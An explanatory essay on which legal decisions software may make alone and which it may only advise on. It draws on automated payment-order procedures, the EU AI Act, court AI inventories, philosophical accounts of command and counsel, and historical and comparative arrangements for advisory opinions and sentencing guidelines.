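# Which Legal Decisions AI May Make and Which It May Only Advise On

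## Decisions, advice and the kinds of AI tool involved

Courts and public authorities use software to search the law, summarise files, forecast results, draft rulings and, in a few procedures, issue orders. Legal systems treat these uses differently, depending mainly on whether the software decides or advises a person who decides. This distinction is much older than computers. Judges have clerks and ministers have advisers, but only the judge or minister can change anybody's legal position. Software has made the distinction harder to see, because a judge can turn a machine's draft into a judgment just by signing it.

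### Decisions, preparatory steps, advice and predictions

A binding decision, such as a judgment, a tax assessment or a refusal of benefits, changes someone's legal position without that person's agreement. European Union law has a test for whether an act is binding, because the EU courts can annul only binding acts. In *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981), the Court of Justice of the European Union looked for binding legal effects on the applicant that bring about "a distinct change in his legal position".

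Many official acts only prepare for a later decision. When the European Commission opens an anti-dumping investigation, for example, the investigation may lead to a duty on imports, but nobody owes anything yet. The EU's Court of First Instance therefore treated the opening notice as a preparatory measure in *Case T-134/95* (1996, European Court Reports). The Court of Justice held in *Case C-147/96* (2000, European Court Reports) that when a procedure has several stages, a challenge must in principle wait for the measure that definitively fixes the institution's position.

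Advice tells someone what they should do, but they may lawfully decline to follow it. An order obliges the recipient because of who gave it, a distinction legal philosophers have developed in theories of command. A prediction, such as "the landlord will win", only describes what will probably happen, so nobody can obey or disobey it. But a prediction can easily become advice. Telling a judge that four in five similar claims succeed hints at how to decide the case, whether or not the software's makers intended it to.

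It also matters whether an administrative authority or a court makes the decision. An administrative authority, such as a tax office or a housing-benefit office, belongs to the executive. It applies the law to individual cases, often in very large numbers, and someone who disagrees with its decision can usually go to court. A court is independent of the parties and settles the dispute between them, and its ruling becomes final once the appeals run out. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to such a ruling. The European Court of Human Rights' August 2024 guide to the article describes a right both to start proceedings and to obtain a court's determination of the dispute. A court can therefore usually correct an automated mistake by the benefits office, but there is no higher court to correct one made by the last court of appeal. Many legal systems make judgments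 a reserved decision, which only a particular human office-holder may take.

Rules also differ in how much choice they leave. Suppose a statute gives every household below a certain income 200 euros a month towards the rent. Once the office knows the income, only one answer is lawful. If the statute adds that the office *may* pay more in cases of hardship, the office has discretion, which is freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. Many rules fall in between. A right to an "appropriate" rent reduction for a broken boiler leaves no discretion, but someone still has to judge what is appropriate.

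The Estonian Supreme Court accepted that an authority may automate discretionary decisions if they are standard, but a human official must decide complex or atypical ones, according to slides by the Estonian judge Ivo Pilving for a talk in Kyiv. The case concerned permits that the country's Environmental Board had issued automatically. The court declared them unlawful because the system took no account of the requirements of "green network" areas, where the Board had broad discretion.

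### One rent claim, five uses of software

This invented case is set in Germany because courts there have automated the last step of such cases. A landlord claims 1,800 euros for three months' unpaid rent. The tenant replies that the heating was broken all winter and that she wrote to him about it.

The software first searches for the relevant law and lists the provisions on rent and defects, along with a few dozen judgments about cold flats. This list has no legal effect. The landlord's lawyer remains responsible for the claim and the judge for the judgment, even if the tool missed the leading case.

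Next, the tool condenses the file, 140 pages of contract, bank statements and letters, into a single page. The legal position is again unchanged, and the judge is still responsible for knowing the file. But a summary leaves things out, and if this one omits the tenant's letter about the heating, the judge may decide a different case from the one the parties brought.

A forecasting tool then compares the claim with past ones and puts the landlord's chance of winning at 80%. That figure reflects how courts have ruled before, but it doesn't explain why this tenant owes this money. The landlord may still find it very useful, since the landlord alone is responsible for deciding whether to sue or settle. For the judge, the figure is only advice and has no legal effect, so the reasons for the ruling have to come from elsewhere.

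At the fourth step the software drafts the judgment, with facts, reasons and an order to pay 1,800 euros plus interest. The draft looks exactly like a binding decision, but it binds nobody until the judge adopts and signs it. From then on the reasons are the judge's own, including any the judge never read. A draft makes rubber-stamping, or approval without real consideration, easier than a search result does, because the judge can finish the case by agreeing.

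In the first four uses, the program is a decision-support tool, which informs a decision that a person makes. In the fifth, the program's own output reaches the tenant.

For this the landlord applies for an order for payment (*Mahnbescheid*) instead of suing. The procedure is a German shortcut for claims to a fixed sum of money, and all the federal states have automated it, according to the German entry in the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*. The landlord enters the claim and the amount on a form and need not send any evidence. The court issues the order without examining whether the claim is justified. The tenant has two weeks to oppose it in writing. If she does, the landlord cannot enforce the order, and either side may ask for ordinary proceedings, in which a judge will hear about the heating. If she does not oppose it, the landlord can apply for an enforcement order,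 which has the force of a provisionally enforceable default judgment. She has two weeks to object to that as well.

Computers handle most of the German payment order procedure (*Mahnverfahren*). Machine processing began in October 1982 and reached every state in January 2009, according to *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der Mahnverfahren (§§ 688 ff. ZPO)* (2009), by the state justice administrations (Justizverwaltungen der Bundesländer). Paper applications generally go straight to data entry, without a prior check by the *Rechtspfleger*, the court officer in charge of such cases. Staff handle exceptions, such as orders for service abroad. According to Šijanski and Barber, section 689(1) of the German code of civil procedure permits this automation, and the computer processes the claim and conducts all further dealings with the parties.

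Responsibility stays with the court that issues the order. The legal effect comes from the statute, which attaches a consequence to the tenant's silence. The software counts the days and makes no finding that she owes 1,800 euros. This is why a program from the early 1980s could do the job, and also why the procedure has limits. Estonia has a similar procedure for debts of up to 8,000 euros. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges there concluded it does not suit consumer credit. Lenders had been ignoring the rules on responsible lending, and a court that looks at no evidence cannot easily notice this.

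### Three possible answers

For a given purpose, the law can allow software to decide alone, allow it only to advise a person who decides, or prohibit its use. Which rule applies depends more on the purpose than on the program. A court might lawfully use a language model to summarise a landlord's file but have no power to let the same model give judgment.

The German payment order is an example of the first answer. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when software produces legal or similarly serious effects without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when the person reviewing the decision considers the case and has the authority, information and time to reach a different result, which excludes a clerk who clicks "approve" on every file.

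Most court software falls under the second answer, and the EU's AI Act attaches conditions to it. The Act classes as high-risk any system meant to help a court research and interpret the law and the evidence, and apply legal rules to the case. The search, summary and drafting tools in the rent case would probably fit that description when a judge uses them. The Act imposes duties on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy for high-risk systems. The main duties apply from December 2027, after a postponement in 2026.

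The Act also gives an example of the third answer. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited crime-prediction systems, but only those that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict that a particular person will offend.

### What courts have adopted

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public list of court technology that gives a rough count of the tools in use. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), adopted in June, counts 176 tools, 51 of them new in 2025. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a copy of the list as it stood on 19 February, gives figures for the whole list by category. Many tools are in two categories, so the columns add up to more than the number of tools.

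| CEPEJ category | Nearest use in the rent case | On the list, February 2026 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search and review | Finding the law | 37 | 9 |
| Decision support | Summarising the file; drafting the judgment | 70 | 33 |
| Prediction of litigation outcomes | Predicting the result | 4 | 2 |
| Triage, allocation and workflow | Issuing the order | 43 | 14 |
| Information and assistance | None | 36 | 25 |
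| Anonymisation | None | 26 | 11 |
| Recording, transcription and translation | None | 17 | 5 |
| Online dispute resolution | None | 10 | 3 |

Courts have adopted AI tools for search and summaries. Austria has a working tool that links the citations in a case file to legal databases, and Spain's judicial documentation centre is piloting one that summarises judgments. Courts are also using AI to help draft decisions, mostly for types of claim filed in the thousands. Frankfurt's local court developed FRAUKE, a pilot that assembles judgments on air passengers' claims from text modules. MAKI, a pilot in Lower Saxony, groups similar cases, suggests a suitable decision pattern and fills in the details of each case. In Brazil, a federal regional court has used SIGMA since 2020 to suggest templates drawn from earlier decisions of the same type.

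Few of the tools predict outcomes, fewer than the four classed as predictive. One of the four is a Bulgarian project still at the planning stage. Another, from Brescia in Italy, guides users through selected past decisions, and a third, in the Chinese province of Hainan, picks out the key facts of a criminal case and writes a judgment. But Prometea, which prosecutors in Buenos Aires use partly to predict outcomes, is classed as decision support.

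Few of the 43 workflow tools issue anything; they typically sort documents or allocate cases to judges. The clearest parallel to the fifth use is Estonia's payment order system, which dates from 2006 and is listed as largely automating the procedure. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), a denial of press stories about a "robot judge", is more exact. Court officials still ran the procedure, which covered about half of all civil cases. The system tracked deadlines and generated and sent every document, none of which needed a signature. The ministry planned to automate the rest. Bulgaria followed in July 2025 with a module for all its 113 courts. Information Services' *Digitalization reduced the time required to examine Orders for Payment Procedures* credits the module with a 65% cut in examination time, but this is the supplier's own figure, since Information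 Services launched the module.

CEPEJ also notes that it has had no reports of fully automated decision-making without any human supervision. This seems to conflict with Germany's four decades of automated payment orders. The two are consistent if the staff who deal with exceptions count as supervisors, or if an order that nobody has examined on its merits does not count as a decision. No tool that CEPEJ describes assesses a defence like the tenant's argument about the heating and then gives judgment by itself.

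Of the 70 decision-support entries, nine are general-purpose AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and eleven are modules of a single Spanish suite. According to the notes to CEPEJ's *Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI*, which hosts the list, some entries are not AI at all and the list may be incomplete. It also leaves out software made for lawyers. The counts are decent evidence that a kind of use exists, but poor evidence of how many judges rely on it and even weaker evidence of results. AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but CEPEJ found no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and countries have yet to set up systematic ways of measuring its impact.

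## What separates advice from an order

The wording of a sentence often doesn't show whether it is advice or an order. In chapter 25 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes complained that people confused the two because both use the imperative. He thought some readers picked whichever meaning suited the conclusion they wanted. To tell advice from orders, he looked at who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion.

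### Command, counsel and exhortation

Hobbes defines a command as telling someone to do a thing "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Counsel tells them to do it because it will benefit them. In his biblical examples, "Honour thy parents" is a command because the reason to obey is God's will, while "Sell all thou hast" is counsel because the hearer stands to gain treasure in heaven. Jesus telling his disciples to fetch an ass from the next village is also a command, because the errand serves him.

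A person may have a duty to obey a command, for instance because they have covenanted, or formally agreed, to obey whoever gives it. Nobody can have a duty to follow counsel, because anyone who ignores it hurts only themselves. But someone who covenants to follow counsel turns it into a command, because they are no longer free to decline it, even if the adviser's words stay the same.

Hobbes held that whoever asks for advice cannot fairly punish the adviser for giving it, however unwelcome it is. But he gave advisers no power. Gabriella Slomp explains in *The Inconvenience of the Legislator's Two Persons* that a right to be heard or followed would have divided the sovereign's power, and that an adviser who can neither judge nor command holds no public office. Slomp still reads good counsel as Hobbes's safeguard against bad commands, because advisers can improve a ruler's judgment even though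 nobody can rid a ruler of passions.

Hobbes had a third category, exhortation, which he defined as "counsel vehemently pressed". An exhorter badly wants the hearer to act, and so plays on common passions with metaphors and examples instead of reasoning carefully about consequences. Hobbes took this pressure as a sign that the speaker was after some private benefit. He compared an exhorter whose advice is good to a judge who takes a reward for a just sentence. He thought exhortation belonged in front of crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. He also noticed that people entitled to give orders often put them in the "tune and phrase of counsel" to make hard work easier to bear, but the hearer still has to obey.

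From the definition of counsel Hobbes derived five conditions for a good counsellor. One of them, access to state papers, concerns foreign affairs, but the others apply to almost any adviser:

- The adviser's interests must not conflict with those of the person advised.
- The reasoning must be as firm, plain and brief as the evidence allows, so that the hearer can see the consequences. Hobbes ruled out conclusions drawn only from examples or from the authority of books, because they show what happened or what somebody thought, and don't show what is good to do.
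- The adviser needs long experience of the particular business. The exception is where an infallible rule exists, as geometry supplies for building. Someone who knows the rule is then a better adviser than someone with all the experience in the world.
- The hearer should consult advisers separately. In an assembly people follow the most eloquent speaker, or keep quiet for fear of giving offence or looking slow, and nobody can question them properly.

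Hobbes thought a ruler did best by consulting several advisers separately, and second best by having no advisers. He thought the worst arrangement was a council that decided by majority, which he compared to playing tennis from a wheelbarrow pushed by people who disagree about where to go.

### Orders that close the question

In a 1982 essay, translated into Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart, 1997), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart draws on Hobbes's definition of command. He argues that Hobbes saw that a commander wants the hearer to act on the commander's will in place of any deliberation of their own. In Hart's view, Jeremy Bentham later missed this when he treated a command as a statement that the speaker wants something done.

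Hart called such a reason peremptory, a term from Roman law for steps in a lawsuit that cut off further argument. A peremptory reason differs from a very strong one because the hearer would have to weigh all the reasons to find the strongest, and the commander means to prevent that weighing. Threats of punishment are a fallback for hearers who weigh the reasons anyway.

Commands are also content-independent, in Hart's term. A commander can order many unrelated things, and the reason to do each is meant to be the same, namely that the commander said so. Ordinary reasons are tied to a particular act. Feeling cold is a reason to close the window but not to open it.

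Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, developed a similar view, and Hart credited Raz's work with showing him how much Hobbes's remark mattered. Kenneth Einar Himma (2007) sets out Raz's theory in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* before attacking it. According to Raz, an authority should base its decision on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The decision then replaces those reasons, so people should not weigh it alongside them. Advice is one more reason to weigh, as when a doctor's warning about salt counts against salty food but the patient can still decide that the food is worth it.

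Suppose that in the rent case from the previous section somebody tells the tenant, "Pay the landlord 1,800 euros by Friday." If the speaker is her lawyer, she will want to know why. The reasons might be that she can't prove she wrote to the landlord about the heating, and that the costs of the case are growing. She can weigh these reasons against her wish to be heard in court, and refuse. If she then loses the case, she bears the loss, but she hasn't wronged the lawyer.

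A judge normally gives reasons for a judgment, but the losing party owes the money whether or not those reasons convince her. If the judge had set the figure at 900 euros, she would owe 900, because the judge ordered it. She may be able to appeal, but she cannot argue about the heating with the bailiff. She can still think the judge got it wrong. Hart wrote as if an order were meant to stop her deliberating, whereas Raz held that the law requires only that she pay.

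The judge's order fits Hobbes's account less well because Hobbes thought commands aim at the commander's own benefit, and the judge gains nothing from this payment. David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, also objects that Hobbes's definition of command would cover a request, since a friend asking for help may offer no reason beyond having asked. On Owens's own definition, a commander creates a duty by declaring an intention to create it, which neither a friend nor a doctor can do.

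Owens argues that an order also shifts responsibility for the decision to the person who gives it. If an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the soldier should leave aside the inconvenience to the owner and the damage to relations with the public, because weighing those was the officer's job. If the confiscation turns out to be pointless, the owner should complain to the officer. The soldier is still responsible for checking that the order is valid and for how he carries it out, and no order excuses an atrocity. If the officer had only asked him to take the car, the soldier would have been responsible for the decision, though the officer might have shared the blame.

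Owens complicates Hobbes's point about covenants with the example of a patient who promises an insurance company to follow a doctor's advice. Hobbes was right that the patient is no longer free to decline, but the patient owes this duty to the insurer because of the promise. The doctor hasn't become a commander, and the patient is still responsible for the consequences.

### Does reliable advice become authority?

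The distinction between weighing advice and obeying orders is not always clear. A patient who cannot assess a specialist's recommendation may do whatever the specialist says. Raz accepted that such a patient sets aside every opposing reason, much as a soldier does. He applied the concept of an exclusionary reason to both, which Moore defines in *Requiem for a Concept* as a reason not to act for certain other reasons.

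Raz's test for legitimate authority, the normal justification thesis, seems to make advice even harder to distinguish from an order. Under this test, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as binding than by relying on their own judgment. A good doctor could pass this test on questions of health, and an accurate forecasting tool could perhaps pass it for a landlord deciding whether to sue. If reliability is enough to confer authority, a sufficiently reliable adviser is entitled to obedience.

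Himma replies that it is usually enough to give good advice great weight. A patient told to eat more fruit can get the whole benefit of the advice and remain free to overrule it. Patients with cancer often check their doctors' advice against the latest research, which can be reasonable because a general practitioner cannot keep up with every field. Himma concedes that this only works for people who can judge the advice. For those who can't, second-guessing may do more harm than good, and it may be sensible to defer completely. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the argument for keeping one's own judgment weakens as the adviser becomes more capable relative to the person advised.

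His other argument holds no matter how good the adviser is. If someone were never wrong about what morality requires and always reported it truthfully, everyone should do what that person says, but only because it was already right. The person's saying so would create no new duty and give nobody permission to force others to comply. Similarly, a patient may be wise to defer completely to a doctor, but the doctor still has no right to be obeyed.

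Raz points to cases where an authority's word changes what people should do, such as a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Himma answers that a driver on the wrong side does wrong by endangering others, and that disobeying the rule-maker is no further wrong. This answer is less convincing for a court, because a judgment has to end the dispute even if the losing side reasonably believes it is mistaken, so it matters a great deal that the judgment came from the court. But this doesn't show that reliability is a source of authority. The landlord and the tenant need one recognised place to get a ruling, and a forecaster doesn't become a second such place by being more accurate.

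In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority, because real authority makes people accountable for complying. In his example from *The Second Person Standpoint*, a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups. A private who refuses wrongs the sergeant, whereas someone who ignores good advice only makes a mistake. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, discusses Darwall's case of a financial expert, who can tell a client what he should do but has no authority to order him to do it.

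Raz replied to Darwall, having already revised parts of his theory. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He also thought that even reasonably just states claim more authority than his test allows them. For legal authority, though, the critics have the stronger argument. A law professor may predict the outcome of appeals better than the judges who hear them, but the professor's opinion does not oblige a tenant to pay rent.

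### What carries over to software

Software has no will and holds no office, so on Hobbes's definition it cannot command anyone. The message "Reject the claim" on a caseworker's screen is an order only if someone with the authority to give it backs it.

Hobbes's definition of counsel applies more easily to AI tools. He defined it by what the adviser "pretendeth" (professes), "whatsoever he intendeth", so a tool can give counsel without having good intentions, or any intentions. The conflicts of interest to look for are those of the company that sells the tool and the authority that sets it up, such as a benefits office that saves money on every refusal. A bare forecast that the landlord has an 80% chance of winning fails the condition on reasoning, because it rests only on examples. The relevant experience is the tool's record on similar disputes. If a rule fixes the answer, as with the flat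 200-euro housing payment, Hobbes preferred correct use of the rule to any amount of experience, and a program can provide that.

Consulting advisers separately takes more care with software than with people. If a law clerk reads the tool's answer before writing a memo, the memo may repeat the tool's opinion instead of giving the judge a second one. A program has no desires, but its designers can still turn advice into exhortation by pressing the user with red warnings, repeated prompts or fluent, one-sided prose.

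Under Hart's account, software could produce binding output. He came to think that a single person's command was a poor model for lawmaking. Legislators follow a recognised procedure, and the result binds because courts accept it, whatever any one legislator wanted. Hart was writing about what people say and do, but a legislature can also give legal effect to a program's output, even though the program has no will, as Germany has done with its automated payment orders. Without such a law, the output binds nobody, however accurate it is.

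Raz's theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but even if it is too simple as it stands, it is reasonable to apply it to a tool. An official who has seen only the supplier's overall accuracy figure doesn't know whether the tool does better than the official on unusual cases. If it does, the official has good reason to trust it on those cases, but the tool still has no right to be obeyed.

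Software cannot take over responsibility from a caseworker as an officer does from a soldier. A caseworker who is free to reject a recommendation, and adopts it, answers for the refusal of benefits that follows. But if the head of the office instructs staff to follow every recommendation, the advice becomes the head's order, much as Hobbes said that counsel becomes a command when someone covenants to follow it. Some legal systems do this openly, by requiring officials to follow an advisory body's opinion. An office can also do it quietly, by calling the output a recommendation and leaving staff no time to depart from it. The EU's Court of Justice had to examine whether a similar label was accurate in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. When staff must follow the recommendation, an applicant who wants to know why she was refused benefits should ask the head of the office, since the caseworker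 had no real choice.

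## How legal systems grade the weight of advice

Hobbes thought that advice turned into a command once someone agreed to follow it. Legal systems have several arrangements between advice and command. The law can let officials choose whether to ask for advice, require them to ask for it, require them to give reasons for rejecting it, or require them to follow it. The official signs the decision in all four cases, so the signature doesn't show how much choice the official had.

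### From optional advice to binding advice

French administrative law has names for most of these arrangements. An authority may always ask for an opinion that no law requires, called an *avis facultatif*. According to *Section II* (2020), a chapter on how French authorities adopt decisions, the authority can decide before the opinion arrives, or rewrite its draft afterwards without asking again. But if it chooses to consult, it must do so properly. The mayor of Évreux voluntarily set up a working group on the town's land-use plan. Fewer than half of those invited came to its only meeting, and some people who weren't members took part. In 1998 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that these faults could have influenced the town council, and that the council's decision on the draft plan was therefore unlawful.

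An *avis simple* is an opinion that the authority need not follow, though the law often requires the authority to ask for it. The main example is a class of decrees on which the government must consult the Conseil d'État. A decree issued without this consultation is illegal. After receiving the opinion, the government can keep its own draft or accept some or all of the suggested changes, but it must ask for another opinion before adding anything that raises new questions.

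An opinion can also become too old to count. Before an expropriation, the authority must ask the state property service what the land is worth, though it need not accept the figure. In a 1996 case, eleven years had passed between the valuation and the official declaration that the project was in the public interest. Land values and planning rules had changed, and the Conseil d'État annulled the declaration because the authority should have asked for a new valuation.

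Courts can annul a decision because of faulty advice even when the advice was non-binding. French courts now annul a decision over a faulty consultation only if the fault may have influenced the result or deprived the people concerned of a safeguard. That test was written for advisory bodies. If courts applied it to software, an official who relied on a recommendation based on the wrong file could lose the case, even though the official had been free to reject the recommendation.

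The Catholic Church has a similar rule in canon 127 of the *Code of Canon Law*. When the law requires a superior, such as a bishop or the head of a religious order, to consult particular people, the superior's act is invalid if the superior doesn't hear them. For example, a bishop cannot close a parish without first hearing the council of priests. After hearing the advice, the superior may go against it, even if it is unanimous, but should have a reason that is "overriding in the superior's judgment". The advisers must give their opinion sincerely.

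This duty is weak because superiors judge their own reasons and the canon doesn't invalidate an act that lacks a good one. An article in Health Progress warns that superiors may be tempted to disregard their councillors, and calls this dangerous to sound government.

A duty to follow advice or explain why not is stronger when somebody else examines the explanation. In the English case of *Munjaz* (2005), doctors at a high-security psychiatric hospital checked on secluded patients less often than a government code of practice advised. The House of Lords held that the code was guidance and that the hospital could depart from it, but only for cogent reasons, which a court would scrutinise. The hospital won by three votes to two, after explaining how its patients differed from those the code was mainly written for. EU banking law relies on publicity instead. National supervisors have two months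 to tell the European Banking Authority whether they will comply with one of its guidelines. If they won't, they must give reasons, and the Authority publishes the fact that they are not complying.

Binding advice, the French *avis conforme*, leaves the decision-maker the least discretion. The authority must seek the advice and follow it, so *Section II* describes the adviser as having a real power of co-decision. For example, the French government can use an emergency expropriation procedure that reduces the owner's safeguards only by a decree to which the Conseil d'État has agreed. But the French textbook *L'essentiel des institutions administratives* says that such an opinion binds the authority only if the authority makes a decision. The Conseil d'État can therefore block the use of this procedure but cannot require it.

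Canon 127 has the same arrangement, which it calls consent. If a superior needs the consent of certain individuals, an act against the opinion of any one of them is invalid. If the superior needs the consent of a group, an absolute majority of those present is enough.

### Legal opinions for judges in medieval Italy

Judges have often asked for advice too. Medieval Italian cities often hired an outsider as judge for a term of six months or a year, and expected him to apply both Roman law and the city's own statutes. From the mid-thirteenth century, these judges increasingly sent difficult cases to academic lawyers for a written opinion, the *consilium sapientis* ("advice of a wise man").

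According to Dean (2007), in *Consilia*, judges wanted these opinions because they didn't know the local law and because they were employees whose conduct was reviewed at the end of their term. In that review, called *sindacato*, residents could bring complaints, and a judge who had ruled wrongly might have to pay. A respected professor's opinion was a good defence. The parties also benefited, since a well-grounded result made trials quicker and cheaper. The most prolific consultant, Baldus de Ubaldis of Perugia, wrote more than 2,000 opinions before his death in 1400.

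Other officials and the parties could also order an opinion. Judges treated an opinion that a litigant had paid for as an argument for that side. Opinions written for judges were the earliest kind, according to *Consilia a inne gatunki literatury prawniczej* (2020), a Polish article on the genre. When a judge ordered one, the parties could typically name jurists they distrusted, and the judge would choose someone else.

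*I consilia giuridici dalla tradizione manoscritta alla stampa* (Murano, 2014) describes how the jurist often wrote the answer on the same sheet as the question and sent it back. The opinion travelled as a folded letter whose signature and seal made it authentic and official. The surviving opinions from San Gimignano, written between 1246 and 1312, are mostly small pieces of paper. One from 1277 measures 116 by 93 millimetres. Later opinions often carried several signatures, usually with the most important jurist first. Nine jurists signed one in Florence in July 1410.

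The jurist's opinion, or *consilium*, was not binding in itself. But many cities had statutes that required the judge to request one if a party wanted it, and then to follow it. In those cities the advice was binding, and the judgment might do little more than repeat it. The statute protected the judge, who could hardly be at fault for obeying it. It also meant that the jurist effectively decided the case, though he had usually not heard the witnesses and did not face the review at the end of the judge's term.

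Opinions also gained weight in less formal ways. Jurists collected them, and the collections became models for similar cases. Judges came under pressure to follow the common opinion of learned jurists, because they risked liability for misreading the law if they departed from it. Venice sent noblemen without legal training to govern its mainland cities. According to Dezza, they relied on permanent legal assessors and, in the most doubtful cases, asked an outside jurist for a *consilium*. A governor who couldn't assess the law himself had little basis for disagreeing with the answer.

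### The mufti and the qadi

Classical Islamic law separates the adviser from the judge more sharply. A mufti answers questions about the law from anyone, including litigants, judges and rulers. Someone who dislikes the answer, called a fatwa, can ignore it or ask another mufti. The ruler appoints a qadi, or judge, to settle disputes. The qadi's judgment binds the parties, and the authorities will enforce it.

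A mufti and a qadi also deal with facts differently. Suppose a tenant asks a mufti whether he owes rent for a house whose roof fell in. The mufti takes the story as given and answers that no rent is due for a house nobody can live in. That answer would apply to any tenant in the same position. If the landlord says the roof never fell in, the mufti can't settle the dispute. A qadi has to hear both sides and establish what happened from witnesses, admissions and oaths.

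The thirteenth-century Egyptian jurist al-Qarafi wrote a book about the difference between a mufti, who gives legal opinions, and a qadi, who judges cases. He compared them to a chief judge's interpreter and deputy. The interpreter must report the chief judge's words accurately and add nothing, while the deputy has authority to make rulings. The difference matters most where jurists disagree, as the schools of Islamic law often do. A mufti can only say which view is right, but a qadi who adopts one of the accepted views settles the question for the parties to the case, and jurists who hold another view must respect the ruling.

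In the Ottoman Empire, muftis held state posts, and a fatwa from the chief mufti in Istanbul carried great weight in court. Litigants often obtained fatwas before a hearing. The question put to the mufti usually replaced the real names with stock ones such as Zeyd and Amr, so the qadi, or judge, still had to find out whether the facts of the case matched those in the question.

The sultan could also turn a fatwa into an order. Ebussuud Efendi, chief mufti under Süleyman the Magnificent, submitted some of his opinions to the sultan, who then directed judges to follow them. One concerned women who married without their guardian's consent. The leading view in the Hanafi school, whose law Ottoman courts applied, allowed an adult woman to do this. After the sultan's decree, judges could no longer accept such marriages. The decree made Ebussuud's opinion binding without changing the reasoning behind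 it.

### US magistrate judges

In the US federal courts, a magistrate judge can issue orders on some questions and only give advice on others. District judges, who hold office for life, appoint magistrate judges for renewable eight-year terms to take over part of the work. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 636, determines how much a magistrate judge's view counts.

On most pretrial matters, such as a dispute over which documents a party must hand over, the magistrate judge decides, and the district judge can reconsider the order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. On questions that may end a case or shape its outcome, such as whether to dismiss a claim or exclude evidence from a criminal trial, the magistrate judge holds any hearing and writes a report with proposed findings and a recommendation. The parties then have 14 days to object. The district judge must decide afresh every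 point a party objects to, and may accept the recommendation, change it, reject it, hear more evidence or send the matter back. In a civil case, the magistrate judge can also conduct the whole trial and enter judgment if all the parties consent.

In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court had to decide how much of a magistrate's work a district judge must redo before ruling. Prosecutors had charged Raddatz with unlawfully receiving a firearm. He asked the court to exclude his statements to federal agents, saying they had promised to have the charge dropped if he cooperated. The agents denied it. A magistrate heard the witnesses, believed the agents, and recommended denying the request. The district judge read the transcript and agreed, without hearing any witness in person.

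The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was enough. The statute required a fresh determination, but Congress had deliberately not required a fresh hearing. The district judge could give the recommendation whatever weight seemed right, and kept the final decision. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that nobody can reliably tell from a written record which witness is lying. The majority conceded part of this. It thought a district judge was unlikely to reject a magistrate's credibility findings without hearing the witnesses, and said that doing so would raise serious questions. So a district judge who has only the transcript is legally free to accept or reject those findings, but can safely only accept them.

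The duty to look afresh also depends on somebody objecting. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985) the Supreme Court held that the statute requires no review of a recommendation that neither side contests. It also allowed appeals courts to treat a party who failed to object as having given up the right to appeal. Silence has a similar effect in the German payment order, where a tenant who does nothing may face enforcement of a claim that no judge has examined.

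### American sentencing guidelines before and after 2005

The US federal sentencing guidelines were nearly binding for almost two decades, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. A commission publishes them under a 1984 statute. The judge assesses the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, then uses a table to find the sentencing range in months. Before the ruling, the judge had to impose a sentence within that range unless the case had unusual features.

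*United States v. Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute. The evidence before the jury supported a sentence of up to 21 years and 10 months. At sentencing, the judge found that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the bottom of the range to 30 years, and Booker was sentenced to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that a binding range based on facts no jury had found violated the right to trial by jury. To remedy this, it struck out the provisions that made the guidelines mandatory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, and they must give specific written reasons for a sentence outside it.

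Making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory has had some odd consequences. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not use a harsher version issued after the crime, because the guidelines strongly influence sentences even as advice. But in *Beckles v. United States* (2017), it held that defendants cannot challenge the guidelines as too vague, because they are only advice.

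Three sets of official figures show how judges used their freedom. Hinojosa's *Prepared Statement* (2006), given to Congress on behalf of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, covers the years around the ruling. The Commission's *Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2012) covers the following years, and its *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* provides the latest figures. The last column of the table adds the sentences that fell below the range at the prosecution's request or with its agreement. The 2025 figure in that column is calculated from the Commission's case counts.

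| Period | Within the range | Within the range, or below it with the prosecution's support |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2001 | 64.0% | 88.4% |
| Fiscal year 2002 | 65.0% | 88.9% |
| May 2003 to June 2004 | 71.7% | 93.7% |
| January 2005 to January 2006, the first year after *Booker* | 62.2% | 85.9% |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 53.9% | 80.7% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 51.5% | 76.6% |

The size of the fall depends on the starting point. The 2003–2004 figures are unusually high because Congress had just passed the PROTECT Act, which restricted sentences outside the range and required appeals courts to review them without deference to the sentencing judge. By 2025, the share of sentences within the range was 20 percentage points lower than in 2003–2004 and 12.5 points lower than in 2001.

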